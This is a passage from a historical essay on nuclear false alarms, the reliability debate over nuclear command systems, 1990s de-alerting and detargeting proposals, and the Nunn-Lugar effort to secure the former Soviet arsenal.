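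The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the episode was "fraught with a tremendous danger." American officials replied dismissively. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought Brezhnev had a point. He wrote that false alerts were not rare and that he was disturbed by how complacently officials handled them.

### The 46-cent chip

At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The duty officer sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. His staff called NORAD, where officers had no sign of an attack. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon the Pentagon's screen showed missiles too.

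The command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. No sensor had detected a launch, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the data showed different attacks at different headquarters. The Pacific commander's airborne command post nevertheless took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

The cause was a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other headquarters. To check that the lines were working, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on June 6 the system produced another false warning, which sent bomber crews to their aircraft again. Brown later wrote to Carter that engineers could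 not make the suspected chip fail in further tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

The Air Force made several changes after these alarms:

- Messages that tested the lines no longer looked like attack warnings.
- NORAD got a screen showing what it was sending to other headquarters, which its officers had previously been unable to see.
- Duty officers at Strategic Air Command had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.
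- Engineers moved testing to a separate facility, which cost $16 million.

NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before November 1979 but was refused for lack of funds. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that the failures of November and June had been preventable. The auditors thought sensors could still misread unusual events, because nobody can design for every exception.

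Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country had not been close to nuclear war, since people had recognized the machines' errors, and that starting the bombers' engines was a prudent way to protect them. But in 1985 GAO officials testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." The senators were right that a launch would have required many more steps, but they considered only the American side. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and respond with one of their own, a defense official could say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good.

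### Five missiles from America

The Soviet alarm of September 26, 1983, came at a much worse time. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that month, killing almost 300 people, and the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The missiles could hit targets in the western Soviet Union in as little as eight minutes, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*.

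That night a Soviet satellite indicated that the United States had launched five land-based missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the warning center, had only minutes to tell his superiors what was happening. The satellite appeared to be working properly. Radars could not yet confirm the launch, because missiles from the American interior would not have risen above their horizon. Petrov reported a false alarm before he knew it was one, partly on instinct and partly because he thought the United States would not start a war with only five missiles. Investigators later found that the satellite had detected sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds.

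The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) goes beyond the evidence when it credits Petrov with stopping a retaliatory launch. He could not launch missiles himself, and officers above him would still have had to believe the warning and obtain an order. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes his duty once as recommending a launch and once as reporting an attack. If he only had to report an attack, several people could still have stopped a launch. But they would have had little time, some of them feared an American first strike that year, and their only evidence would have come from a satellite that appeared to be working.

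### The Norwegian rocket

On January 25, 1995, a Russian radar detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway on a path like that of a missile launched from an American submarine. A single missile could have begun a larger attack, perhaps by exploding at high altitude to blind the radars. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar operators.

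The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who activated the briefcase he would use to communicate with his commanders in a nuclear attack. Officials could check the warning against a second kind of sensor, which Petrov could not do. Russian satellites showed no launches from American missile fields, and officials declared a false alarm. The alert was over by the time the rocket came down, about 24 minutes after launch.

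The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns against keeping missiles on high alert, writes that Russian forces went on full alert and that Yeltsin prepared to retaliate. The evidence about Yeltsin comes largely from his own remarks to reporters the next day. He was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya at the time, and skeptics have suggested that he exaggerated. If he did open the briefcase, that would show that the warning reached him, but it would not show that he was close to ordering a launch.

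### How likely is an attack, given an alarm?

A warning system can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it reports an attack, because attacks are so rare. Suppose that a sensor detects 99 percent of real attacks and produces a serious false alarm on one day in 200, or about twice a year. In calm times the chance that an attack begins on any given day is one in a million. All these figures are invented. The probability that an alarm is real is then

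P = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.005 × 0.999999)

or about one in 5,000. Now add an independent second sensor, which also detects 99 percent of attacks and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000. The table shows how the answer changes in a crisis, when an attack is more likely to begin with.

| Situation | Chance of an attack that day | Chance it is real after one alarm | If the second sensor confirms | If the second sensor shows nothing |
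|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 16% | 0.0002% |
| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 100 | 67% | 99.95% | 2% |

Every row assumes the same hardware. In calm times, even two sensors that both report an attack are probably wrong. In the severe crisis, a single alarm makes an attack more likely than not. At that point, in Schelling's example, a leader with vulnerable missiles might think it safer to strike first. If the leader waits for a second sensor and it shows nothing, the risk falls back to 2 percent.

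A crisis may also make false alarms more common, because forces are moving and tired crews are running equipment in unfamiliar ways. If the false-alarm rate tripled, the 17 percent in the table would fall to about 6 percent. Officers could easily miss this, because the crisis would also make them more inclined to believe an alarm.

Other clues can help a commander judge whether an alarm is false. Nikita Khrushchev was in New York during the moonrise alarm of 1960, which made a Soviet attack on the United States hard to believe. The five missiles that Petrov's system reported were an unlikely way to begin a war. But a commander who dismisses every alarm in calm times gives an enemy a good time to attack, and nobody knows the true chance of an attack on a given day. A leader can use the calculation to see why he should wait for more evidence, but not to decide when to stop waiting.

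### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These technologies are complex, so small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, because each is another part that can interact with the rest. His theory predicts that nuclear forces will have repeated failures that surprise the people in charge and, given enough time, a catastrophe.

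Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, were more hopeful. They had studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, where people did dangerous work for years with remarkably few disasters. In their approach, known as high-reliability theory, good results come from leaders who put safety first, backup equipment, constant training, staff who can act on their own judgment, and learning from mistakes. Such an organization should catch its false alarms and have fewer of them over time.

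Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose nuclear weapons because they looked like a hard case for Perrow's theory. There had been no accidental war, and the stakes clearly justified every precaution. If the theory fitted even this record, it would probably fit others.

In the archives, Sagan found a long series of failures during the Cuban missile crisis alone. A guard in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing a fence, thinking it was an intruder. This set off the wrong alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin, where pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters and an officer had to drive his car onto the runway to stop the planes. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, Strategic Air Command armed most of the test missiles with nuclear warheads, then went ahead with a scheduled test launch of another missile from the same base.

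Another of his cases, which the Union of Concerned Scientists retells, shows how small failures combine. On October 28, 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile was about to hit Tampa, Florida. They were running a tape that simulated a launch from Cuba just as a real satellite came over the horizon. Other radars that should have checked the report were not operating. The facility that normally warned the operators about passing satellites was doing other work because of the crisis. NORAD learned the report was false when nothing exploded in Tampa.

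Sagan also found that organizations learned poorly. After November 1979, officials told NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert that had never happened. Officials tended to blame a cheap chip or a single mistake instead of the design that let a small error spread. Backups could also create new dangers, as the armed bomber watching the Thule radar had. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the evidence better, and added a political reason, that people who might be blamed for an accident have an interest in concealing it.

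La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had attacked a straw man, since the Berkeley group had described how some unusual organizations worked and had never claimed that good management guaranteed safety. Critics have also complained that Perrow's theory is hard to disprove. A disaster confirms it, and if no disaster happens, its supporters can say that not enough time has passed. Every case in Sagan's book ended safely, which high-reliability theorists could count in their favor.

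Which view a failure supports depends on what stopped it. In June 1980, officers could compare NORAD's messages with direct sensor feeds that engineers had installed for that purpose, which is good evidence for the Berkeley view. At Volk Field, safety depended on a man reaching the runway in time. Sagan's evidence is strongest where people had to improvise, and there are enough of those cases to make the good record look less like a result of design, though they cannot prove that a catastrophe was inevitable.

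In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Peter Feaver predicted that civilian leaders would delegate authority over nuclear weapons to officers when they feared a sudden attack and keep tight control when they distrusted the military. Eisenhower's secret instructions and Kennedy's locks fit this pattern fairly well. However, tight civilian control does little to reduce the danger of a false warning, because a president can believe one as easily as a general can.

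In *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), Blair argued that the main danger lay in the command system. It was easier to destroy than the missiles, so both sides had prepared to launch quickly while they still could. He thought the United States had weakened an important safeguard in the late 1970s by adding launch under attack to its war plan, since commanders no longer needed to wait for proof of an attack. He expected the danger to rise steeply in a crisis, as each side saw the other's forces getting ready and raised its own alert. This view implied that giving leaders more time would help more than better sensors and training, and it led Blair to campaign for de-alerting.

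### What a quiet record can prove

No accidental nuclear war occurred in the 65 years from 1961 through 2025. The chance of this would have been about 52 percent if the annual risk had been 1 percent, and about 94 percent if it had been 0.1 percent. The record therefore favors the lower figure by less than two to one. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, it cannot rule out an annual risk of 4.5 percent. These calculations also assume that the risk was the same every year, although 1962 was plainly more dangerous than 1995. The record is also biased, because a war that destroyed most of civilization would have left few people to examine it.

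Near misses are more informative because there have been more of them. In another invented example, serious false alarms occur twice a year, one in 50 happens during a crisis, and in one of every 100 of those cases all the remaining checks fail. The risk of accidental war from this source is then

2 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 1/2,500 a year

Records of past alarms can give a reasonable estimate of the first number and a rough one of the second. They provide very little evidence about the third, because the remaining checks have never all failed. If the third number were one in ten, the risk would be one in 250 a year.

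Near misses are most useful for showing how a system fails. Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, argues that a false alarm in calm times is unlikely to start a war but can reveal a weakness that would be much more dangerous in a crisis. He doubts that anyone can calculate a precise risk from such cases. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the captain of a Soviet submarine, harassed by American depth charges, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Of the three senior officers on board, only Vasili Arkhipov is said to have objected at first, and he prevailed. Bennett asks whether that made the odds of an attack one in three, or whether Arkhipov usually won such arguments.

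Lists of near misses can also overstate or understate the danger. The Union of Concerned Scientists acknowledges that in most known incidents only one or two things went wrong, so many of them posed little danger in themselves. But governments conceal incidents, and almost nothing is public about false alarms in Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Some of these countries would have even less time to check a warning.

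## 1991 to 1997: standing down, detargeting and proposals to slow launches

Blair campaigned for de-alerting, which means making physical or procedural changes that lengthen the time needed to launch. He reasoned that if missiles took hours or days to get ready, nobody could fire them in response to a few minutes of bad radar data. The United States and the Soviet Union had already slowed part of their forces in the autumn of 1991, though mostly for other reasons.

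### The bombers stand down

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that American strategic bombers would come off the ground alert they had kept since the 1950s. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) reports that Bush acted on the advice of General George Butler, head of Strategic Air Command, and that the stand-down took only a few days. Air Force crews soon unloaded the weapons and stored them. Sandia's engineers had asked in 1974 for limits on this kind of alert, and Bush went further by ending it.

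He also gave up most tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. In *Statement on the United States Nuclear Weapons Initiative*, Bush (1992) recalled ordering the military to bring home and destroy its "entire worldwide inventory" of ground-launched tactical weapons. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, replied with promises of his own eight days after the speech. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, president of the newly independent Russia, confirmed Gorbachev's promises and added to them. These pledges became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

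| Weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched tactical weapons | Destroy all of them | Destroy artillery shells, mines and short-range missile warheads | Confirmed |
| Naval tactical weapons | Remove from surface ships and attack submarines; destroy many | Remove from ships and similar submarines; destroy some | Destroy a third |
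| Air-defense warheads | None in this pledge | Move to central storage; destroy some | Destroy half |
| Strategic bombers | Off alert, weapons in storage | Keep at low readiness | Confirmed |
| Strategic missiles | Take 450 Minuteman IIs and the missiles on 10 submarines off alert | Take more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines off alert; keep rail-based missiles in garrison | Confirmed |

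Bush also canceled several planned weapons, including a rail-based version of the Peacekeeper (MX) missile. *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* (Bailey and Barish, 1998), a critique from the Livermore laboratory, includes the SRAM-A among the weapons Bush gave up. Secretary of Defense Cheney had taken that missile off alert a year earlier. In January 1992 the president limited production of the B-2 bomber and two types of missile.

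By mid-1992 the United States had completed its withdrawals, and the Soviet tactical warheads in Ukraine had gone to Russia. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* puts the total withdrawn from service by both sides at perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons, the deepest reductions in nuclear arsenals to date.

### Why Bush did not wait for a treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, in July 1991, after nine years of negotiation. Three weeks later, a group of Soviet officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev. According to Blair and his co-authors, the normal chain of command for Soviet nuclear weapons broke down during the coup, and for three days the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff held the power to launch. The coup failed, but the Soviet Union was breaking up, and several republics that might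 soon be independent had nuclear weapons on their territory. Negotiating another treaty would have meant years of argument over definitions and inspections while those weapons stayed where they were.

Immediately after the coup, Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, began discussing what to do, and Bush gave his speech five weeks later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*. Koch writes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* that even close allies learned of the plan only hours beforehand, and only at the most senior level. On the day of the speech, Bush telephoned Gorbachev, Yeltsin and the leaders of Britain, France and Germany and asked for their reactions, but there was no time for detailed consultation.

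Bush could move this fast because, as Koch notes, only two parts of his plan required Soviet agreement, a proposal for talks and a proposal for the treaty that became START II. In the text published by the George H. W. Bush Presidential Library, he spoke of steps that the two countries might take "some on our own, some on their own, some together." Gorbachev could therefore respond with orders of his own, and neither leader needed a legislature to ratify anything.

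It also helped that each step was worth taking even if the other side did nothing. The Minuteman IIs were due for destruction under START I anyway. Storing the bombers' weapons saved money, according to Bailey and Barish, and withdrawing naval weapons saved the cost of guarding them and training sailors to handle them. Bush left the Trident submarines alone, and the Los Angeles Times noted that one submarine's warheads could still destroy the Soviet Union's 50 largest cities within half an hour. As with the airborne alert flights of the 1960s, the government gave up the more dangerous practice once other weapons could do the same job.

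### Promises that nobody could check

To move quickly, the governments made pledges that had no legal force and included no inspections. Under START I, inspectors could count long-range missiles and bombers because these are large and have known bases. But a nuclear artillery shell fits in the back of a truck, and satellite images can't show whether a warhead in a depot is going to be destroyed.

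American officials have since questioned whether Russia kept all its promises, particularly about weapons for its ground forces. The US government has estimated that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads, a range too wide to show whether Russia destroyed the share it had promised.

In 1991, however, moving the warheads mattered more than destroying them for preventing accidents or theft. Even a shell that Russia secretly kept in a central depot was farther from a frightened or rebellious artillery unit than before. The security of the depots was a separate problem, and American aid to Russia soon concentrated on it. The lack of verification mainly harmed later arms control, because the two countries had no agreed count of tactical weapons to start from.

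### What a detargeted missile holds

In January 1994 Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton agreed to stop routinely aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries. In the *Moscow Declaration* (1994), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, they promised to do so by May 30 and said they would no longer operate their forces "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries."

A ballistic missile needs its target before launch because its guidance system uses the coordinates to steer during the few minutes that the engines burn, after which the warheads coast. According to the White House (1994), computers in the weapon system store several targets or sets of targets for each missile. Until 1994, the routine setting for a missile on alert was a target from the war plan.

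Under the agreement, the Trident I, Trident II and Peacekeeper missiles hold no targeting information. The Minuteman III can't be left without a target because its older computer needs a constant reference to stay aligned, so the Air Force targeted it at open ocean. According to The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets*, the Russian military was to remove the flight programs from its missiles.

Detargeting did not erase the war plans. Feiveson (2000), in *How to lengthen the nuclear fuse*, called the pact symbolic because the missiles kept their wartime targets in computer memory. That seems to contradict the White House, but they may both be right if the targets stayed in the launch equipment and only the missile's own settings changed. Blair and his co-authors say commanders could reload the coordinates within seconds, and the Federation of American Scientists gives a range of seconds to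 minutes. Detargeting therefore offers almost no protection against a launch prompted by a false warning, since a leader who believes an attack is coming has several minutes to decide and a crew needs only a small part of that time to restore the target. It also offers little protection against a crew that can both choose a target and launch without authority.

Detargeting might help in the much rarer case of a missile that launches by itself because of a technical fault. Neither country could order a missile to destroy itself after launch, but an American Minuteman III would fly toward the ocean instead of a city. Blair and his co-authors write that a Russian missile without a program would automatically switch back to its main wartime target, perhaps a Minuteman silo in Montana or a command center in Washington. They cite no document for this, and public sources don't settle the question.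 If they are right, the agreement protected only Russians from this kind of accident. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting a Very Small Comfort* assumed the opposite, arguing that the agreement made accidental war somewhat less likely because a stray Russian missile would no longer be aimed at the United States.

Outside observers were not allowed to check the missiles' new settings, and even an inspector who saw them could not have known what they would be an hour later. The Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting* (1998) records that in June 1997 the House of Representatives debated whether the president should certify that Russia had detargeted its missiles.

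In May 1997, Yeltsin extended his detargeting promise to all of NATO. He startled his hosts in Paris by announcing that Russia would remove the "warheads" from missiles aimed at member states, but his aides quickly explained that he had meant only the targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997). Crews could retarget the missiles in less than a minute, whereas reinstalling the warheads would have taken weeks, which is why supporters of de-alerting wanted them removed.

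### Ways to slow a launch

In 1997 Blair and his co-authors estimated that the United States and Russia could still fire more than 5,000 warheads at each other within half an hour. They thought Russia had the stronger reason to launch on warning, because much of the force it had built to survive an attack was no longer hidden. Its navy usually had only two of 26 missile submarines on patrol. It kept about 40 regiments of truck-mounted missiles in garages and could afford to disperse only one or two. Its 36 rail-based missiles had stayed in their garrisons since Gorbachev confined them there in 1991. He meant to reassure the United States, but the order also made the missiles easier to destroy, which gave Russian officers another reason to fire early.

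Russia's equipment was also in poor condition. Only a third of its modern warning radars worked, and seven times in the autumn of 1996, thieves dug up communications cables for their copper and disrupted operations at nuclear weapons centers. The 1995 alarm over the Norwegian rocket suggested what might happen if officers had to interpret an ambiguous warning with such equipment.

Bailey and Barish disputed this account. Russian officials had repudiated a defense minister's warning that the weapons might become uncontrollable, and General Eugene Habiger, the head of US Strategic Command, had called security "excellent" after visiting Russian storage sites. His hosts had chosen what he saw, and although his visits provided useful evidence about guards and fences, they provided little evidence about whether a worn-out radar network could distinguish a research rocket from an attack.

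Engineers can slow a launch at several points. The simplest method for a missile in a silo is to pin open the switches that let its engines ignite. The launch crew, in a control center some distance away, can't reverse this by turning their keys. Someone has to enter each silo, remove the pins and close the switches. The Air Force had done much the same to the Minuteman IIs in 1991. According to Bailey and Barish, it removed panels from the control centers, installed safety switches at the silos over a few days, and only later took out the warheads and missiles. It destroyed the last of those silos at the end of 1997.

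Putting stored warheads back on their missiles would take weeks. The United States preferred removing and storing warheads as the method for Russian missiles, but Russian experts said their country had too little space to store so many. They were considering other steps, such as removing the battery that powers the guidance system in flight, or replacing the pointed nose cone with a flat cover that would make the missile unable to fly. *From Nuclear Deterrence to Mutual Safety* suggests putting heavy objects on silo lids and removing the explosive charges that blow the lids open.

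About half of the American submarines on patrol were already on modified alert as they traveled to their stations. Their crews needed about 18 hours to prepare to fire, partly because they had to remove plates that covered the launch tubes. Blair and his co-authors wanted submarines to stay in a similar condition, at least 24 hours from being ready to fire and mostly out of range of Russian targets. American crews could lengthen the delay by removing the missiles' guidance systems and storing them on board. Russian crews could not do this because they had no access to their missiles from inside the submarine.

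The main proposals compare as follows, with detargeting included for contrast:

| Step | Time to reverse | How the other side could check | Hazard reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the target settings | Seconds to minutes | No practical way | Damage from a missile that launches by itself, at least on the American side |
| Pin open ignition switches in silos | A crew visit to each silo, so probably days for the whole force | On-site inspection | Launch on a false warning; launch by a rogue crew in a control center |
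| Remove the device that opens a Russian silo lid | As long as it takes to bring a large crane to each silo | On-site inspection | The same |
| Put warheads in storage | Weeks | Satellites and on-site inspection | The same, and a warhead on a missile that has an accident |
| Keep submarines at sea on modified alert | About 18 hours, or at least 24 under the proposal | Only with elaborate new arrangements | Launch on a false warning; hasty launch by a crew |
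| Disable truck launchers | At least a few hours | On-site inspection | Launch on a false warning; unauthorized launch |

START I already allowed random inspections, and Blair and his co-authors proposed using some of them for this purpose. Later, electronic seals might report by satellite whether anyone had put a removed component back. They wanted the United States to act first, because its forces were stronger and Russian planners feared its most accurate warheads. They thought most of the work would take a year or two.

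Bailey and Barish complained that much of this plan was really early retirement. A de-alerted weapon must be able to return to service, but one awaiting destruction never has to, so nobody needs to worry about how quickly an enemy could restore it. Their complaint applies to roughly half of the steps in the 1997 plan. The rest, including the pins in the Minuteman IIIs and the delay on submarines, applied to weapons the United States meant to keep. Bailey and Barish also warned that if the United States retired weapons before START II was ratified, Russia would benefit from the American cuts without accepting its own obligations.

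### Would a crisis set off a race?

The most serious objection to de-alerting is that it might be dangerous in a crisis, even if it is safe in calm times. Bailey and Barish argued that a missile that can't be fired soon is an inviting target. One country might restore its missiles faster than the other, or might secretly never have disabled them, and then strike while its enemy's still couldn't be fired. Knowing this, each country would want to start restoring its missiles first. But an American president might hesitate to restore any for fear of provoking an attack. In peacetime, both militaries would compete to make restoration faster, which Bailey and Barish called a "regeneration-of-arms race," and might cut corners on safety.

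The strength of this objection depends on how much a country would lose if its enemy finished first. Under the 1997 plan, six American submarines with up to 576 warheads would remain hidden at sea. An enemy could not find them to attack them, whether their crews needed fifteen minutes or a day to get ready. If it destroyed every American silo, it would still face several hundred warheads a day or so later. Bailey and Barish acknowledge that the United States relies heavily on this concealment. Their claim that de-alerted forces might no longer deter an attack is therefore much weaker when some of those forces are at sea.

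At these numbers, neither country could disarm the other with submarines alone. If it takes two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying one silo, an attack on the roughly 340 silo-based missiles Russia would have left would need 680 warheads, more than the American submarines on patrol would carry. An attack on the roughly 500 Minuteman silos would need 1,000, and Russia would have at most 400 at sea. To disarm the other side, either country would first have to restore many of its land-based missiles.

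The crucial design choice is therefore how quickly crews can restore the missiles. Each of the roughly 500 Minuteman III missiles carried three warheads. If crews could pull all the pins in one night, the United States would have another 1,500 warheads ready by morning, easily enough to attack every Russian silo. If they could restore only 20 missiles a day, a two-day lead would add 120 warheads, enough for 60 silos, and Russia would have had time to notice and respond. Pins are the quickest step to take, but because they can also be removed quickly, they are the most likely to start a race. Blair and his co-authors proposed replacing them with something much slower to reverse, provided Russia did the same.

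Slow restoration gives a bigger advantage to a country that cheats. A country that had hidden 100 ready missiles with three warheads each could attack 150 silos before its enemy had restored more than a few of its own missiles. Longer delays therefore need better inspection, and submarines were the hardest forces to inspect.

De-alerting was also riskier for Russia than for the United States. If Russia's two submarines on patrol were found and sunk, its only hidden warheads would be the nine to 18 on trucks in the field. To show that Russia was not on a hair trigger, Bailey and Barish quoted a Russian general, Vladimir Dvorkin, who said it relied mainly on mobile missiles that could survive an attack. If so, Russia could slow the launch of its silo-based missiles without much danger, which undercuts Bailey and Barish's own objection. But Blair and his co-authors said that nearly all the mobile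 missiles sat in garages. In that case, Russia would have needed to hide more of them before it could safely slow the rest, and it had little money to do so.

Supporters of de-alerting also reply that forces on alert already have the same problem. Hoover Press' *De-alerting Strategic Forces* argues that a serious crisis could start a "re-alerting race" between the present forces, and that planners can design de-alerted forces to reduce this danger. In a crisis, Russia would try to send submarines out of port and missile trucks out of garages while the United States loaded its bombers, and each might mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that missiles on alert are stable, but it doesn't prove that a de-alerted force would be more stable. That would depend on details such as the order in which weapons returned to alert and whether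 each side could see what the other was doing. For example, a plan could let both countries hide more submarines and trucks first and restore their silo missiles last, so that the early steps made each less afraid of a surprise attack without making it better able to launch one.

The bombers provide some practical evidence, since they had been off alert since 1991 and no race to reload them had followed. Crews could have loaded them much faster than technicians could return warheads to missiles. But the two countries had no crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in those years, and other American weapons were still on alert.

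Science for Peace favors the simpler change of having leaders give up launch on warning and wait for proof of an attack before they retaliate. This needs no verification, because a country that stops reacting to false alarms is safer from its own mistakes even if its enemy does not believe it has stopped. Since the change requires only an order, a president could make it quickly but could also reverse it in the middle of an alarm. It also would not stop a crew from launching without orders, whereas a pin in the silo would.

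Neither government took its main missile force off alert. Bailey and Barish reported in 1998 that there was little inclination in Washington to do so. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) found that the two countries still had many hundreds of weapons ready to launch within minutes.

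## 1991 to the 2010s: securing the former Soviet arsenal

The central depots taking in the old Soviet warheads still needed guards. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a policy group in Washington, counts 30,000 nuclear weapons left in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. Ashton Carter, a physicist who worked on the problem from the start and later became secretary of defense, told the Pentagon's news service that no nuclear nation had ever disintegrated before.

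### Guards and ledgers

The Soviet Union had protected its nuclear material mainly with soldiers, secret police, closed cities and sealed borders. After 1991 the borders opened, and guards and scientists sometimes went months without pay.

Nobody knew exactly how much material needed guarding. Soviet plants kept records to show they had met their production targets, and wrote off a fixed percentage of material as waste. Some managers kept an unrecorded reserve to make up for production shortfalls. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a worker at the Luch plant near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time, without exceeding the plant's allowance for losses. The police caught him by chance. At a hypothetical plant that processes 1,000 kilograms a year and writes off up to 3 percent, a thief could take 30 kilograms without creating a discrepancy in the records.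 The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, may be enough for a bomb.

Command of the weapons was also uncertain. The General Staff in Moscow held the codes for the strategic missiles, so Ukraine could not simply fire the ones on its territory. But the August coup had raised doubts about who controlled Moscow. Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, visited Mikhail Gorbachev soon afterwards and asked whether he had lost control of the weapons. Gorbachev did not answer, and Nunn took his silence to mean that he had, according to NTI (2012), the organization Nunn later helped to found.

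### How Congress came to pay for it

That autumn Nunn and Representative Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, put $1 billion for the Soviet Union into a $291 billion defense bill. The money would have paid for food and medicine as well as dismantling weapons. They had to withdraw the proposal within about a week, as the Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon's Bill* reported. The country was in a recession, and a Democrat had just won an upset Senate election in Pennsylvania by stressing needs at home. Members of both parties told Nunn that they agreed with him but that their constituents wanted help for Americans first, and President Bush said only that he had "no objection."

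Twelve days later the Senate passed a smaller version by 86 votes to 8, according to Voteview. Nunn's new partner was Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican. Their plan let the president use up to one-sixth of one percent of the existing defense budget, or about $485 million, to answer a Soviet request for help with nearly 15,000 tactical weapons. Lugar warned that the alternative was "a quantum leap in the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid*. Even senators who would not vote for foreign aid could support this plan, because a warhead stolen in Ukraine might end up in an American city. The final law, which Bush signed on December 12, authorized $400 million.

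Between the failure of the first plan and the Senate's vote on the second, Nunn and Lugar gathered senators to hear from Carter and other experts, and from visiting Russians who described the coming collapse. Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report* discusses whether the first attempt can serve as a control, so that comparing it with the second shows what the experts contributed. It is a poor control because the second bill also asked for less money, emphasized weapons over relief and had a Republican sponsor. The briefings probably helped, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the other changes.

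### Trains, silos and submarines

The program became known as Nunn-Lugar, or Cooperative Threat Reduction. Its first aim was to make warheads safer on their way to Russian depots, because they are more exposed to crashes, fires and thieves on a train than in a bunker. The United States supplied armored blankets to protect warheads from bullets and fragments, better railcars, and equipment for responding to accidents. It also spent several hundred million dollars on a fortified store at Mayak, in the Urals, for plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons.

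Dismantling missiles took much more equipment. At a silo, Russian crews removed the warhead, drained the toxic fuel, lifted out the missile and cut it up, then blew up the silo. At a shipyard, they unloaded a submarine's missiles, removed the fuel from its reactor and cut out the section that held the launch tubes. American contractors supplied cranes, cutting tools and fuel tanks, and later paid Russian firms to do much of the work.

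Lugar's office published a running scorecard based on Pentagon figures. By 2012 it listed about 7,600 strategic warheads deactivated, about 900 land-based missiles and nearly 500 silos destroyed, and 33 missile submarines and 155 bombers eliminated. A warhead counted as deactivated once crews had removed it from its missile or bomber. Americans did not watch Russians dismantle the warheads themselves. The Pentagon spent about $8 billion over twenty years, or around $400 million a year, which was roughly 0.14 percent of the 1992 defense bill. The Departments of Energy and State spent billions more on their own programs.

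Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads, Kazakhstan about 1,400 and Belarus about 80. All three sent them to Russia, and Belarus finished last, in November 1996. Ukraine held out for better terms than the others, and in January 1994 it agreed to give up its warheads in return for reactor fuel, American money and promises from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. Russia broke its promise in 2014 and again in 2022, and many Ukrainians now think their government gave up too much. Keeping the weapons would have meant replacing Moscow's launch controls and maintaining aging warheads without a weapons laboratory. Ukraine had factories that had built Soviet missiles, so it could probably have done this in time, but for some years it would have had a large arsenal under improvised control.

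### Project Sapphire

In 1993 Andrew Weber, an American diplomat in Kazakhstan, learned that a metal plant in the city of Ust-Kamenogorsk held about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium left over from a Soviet program to make submarine fuel. Early in 1994 he visited the plant with an engineer from Oak Ridge, the main American site for handling such uranium. The engineer took samples, which proved to be about 90 percent uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb, so the plant had enough for about 21 bombs. The uranium sat in a storeroom with little more than a padlock on the door, and American officials worried about Iran's interest in the plant.

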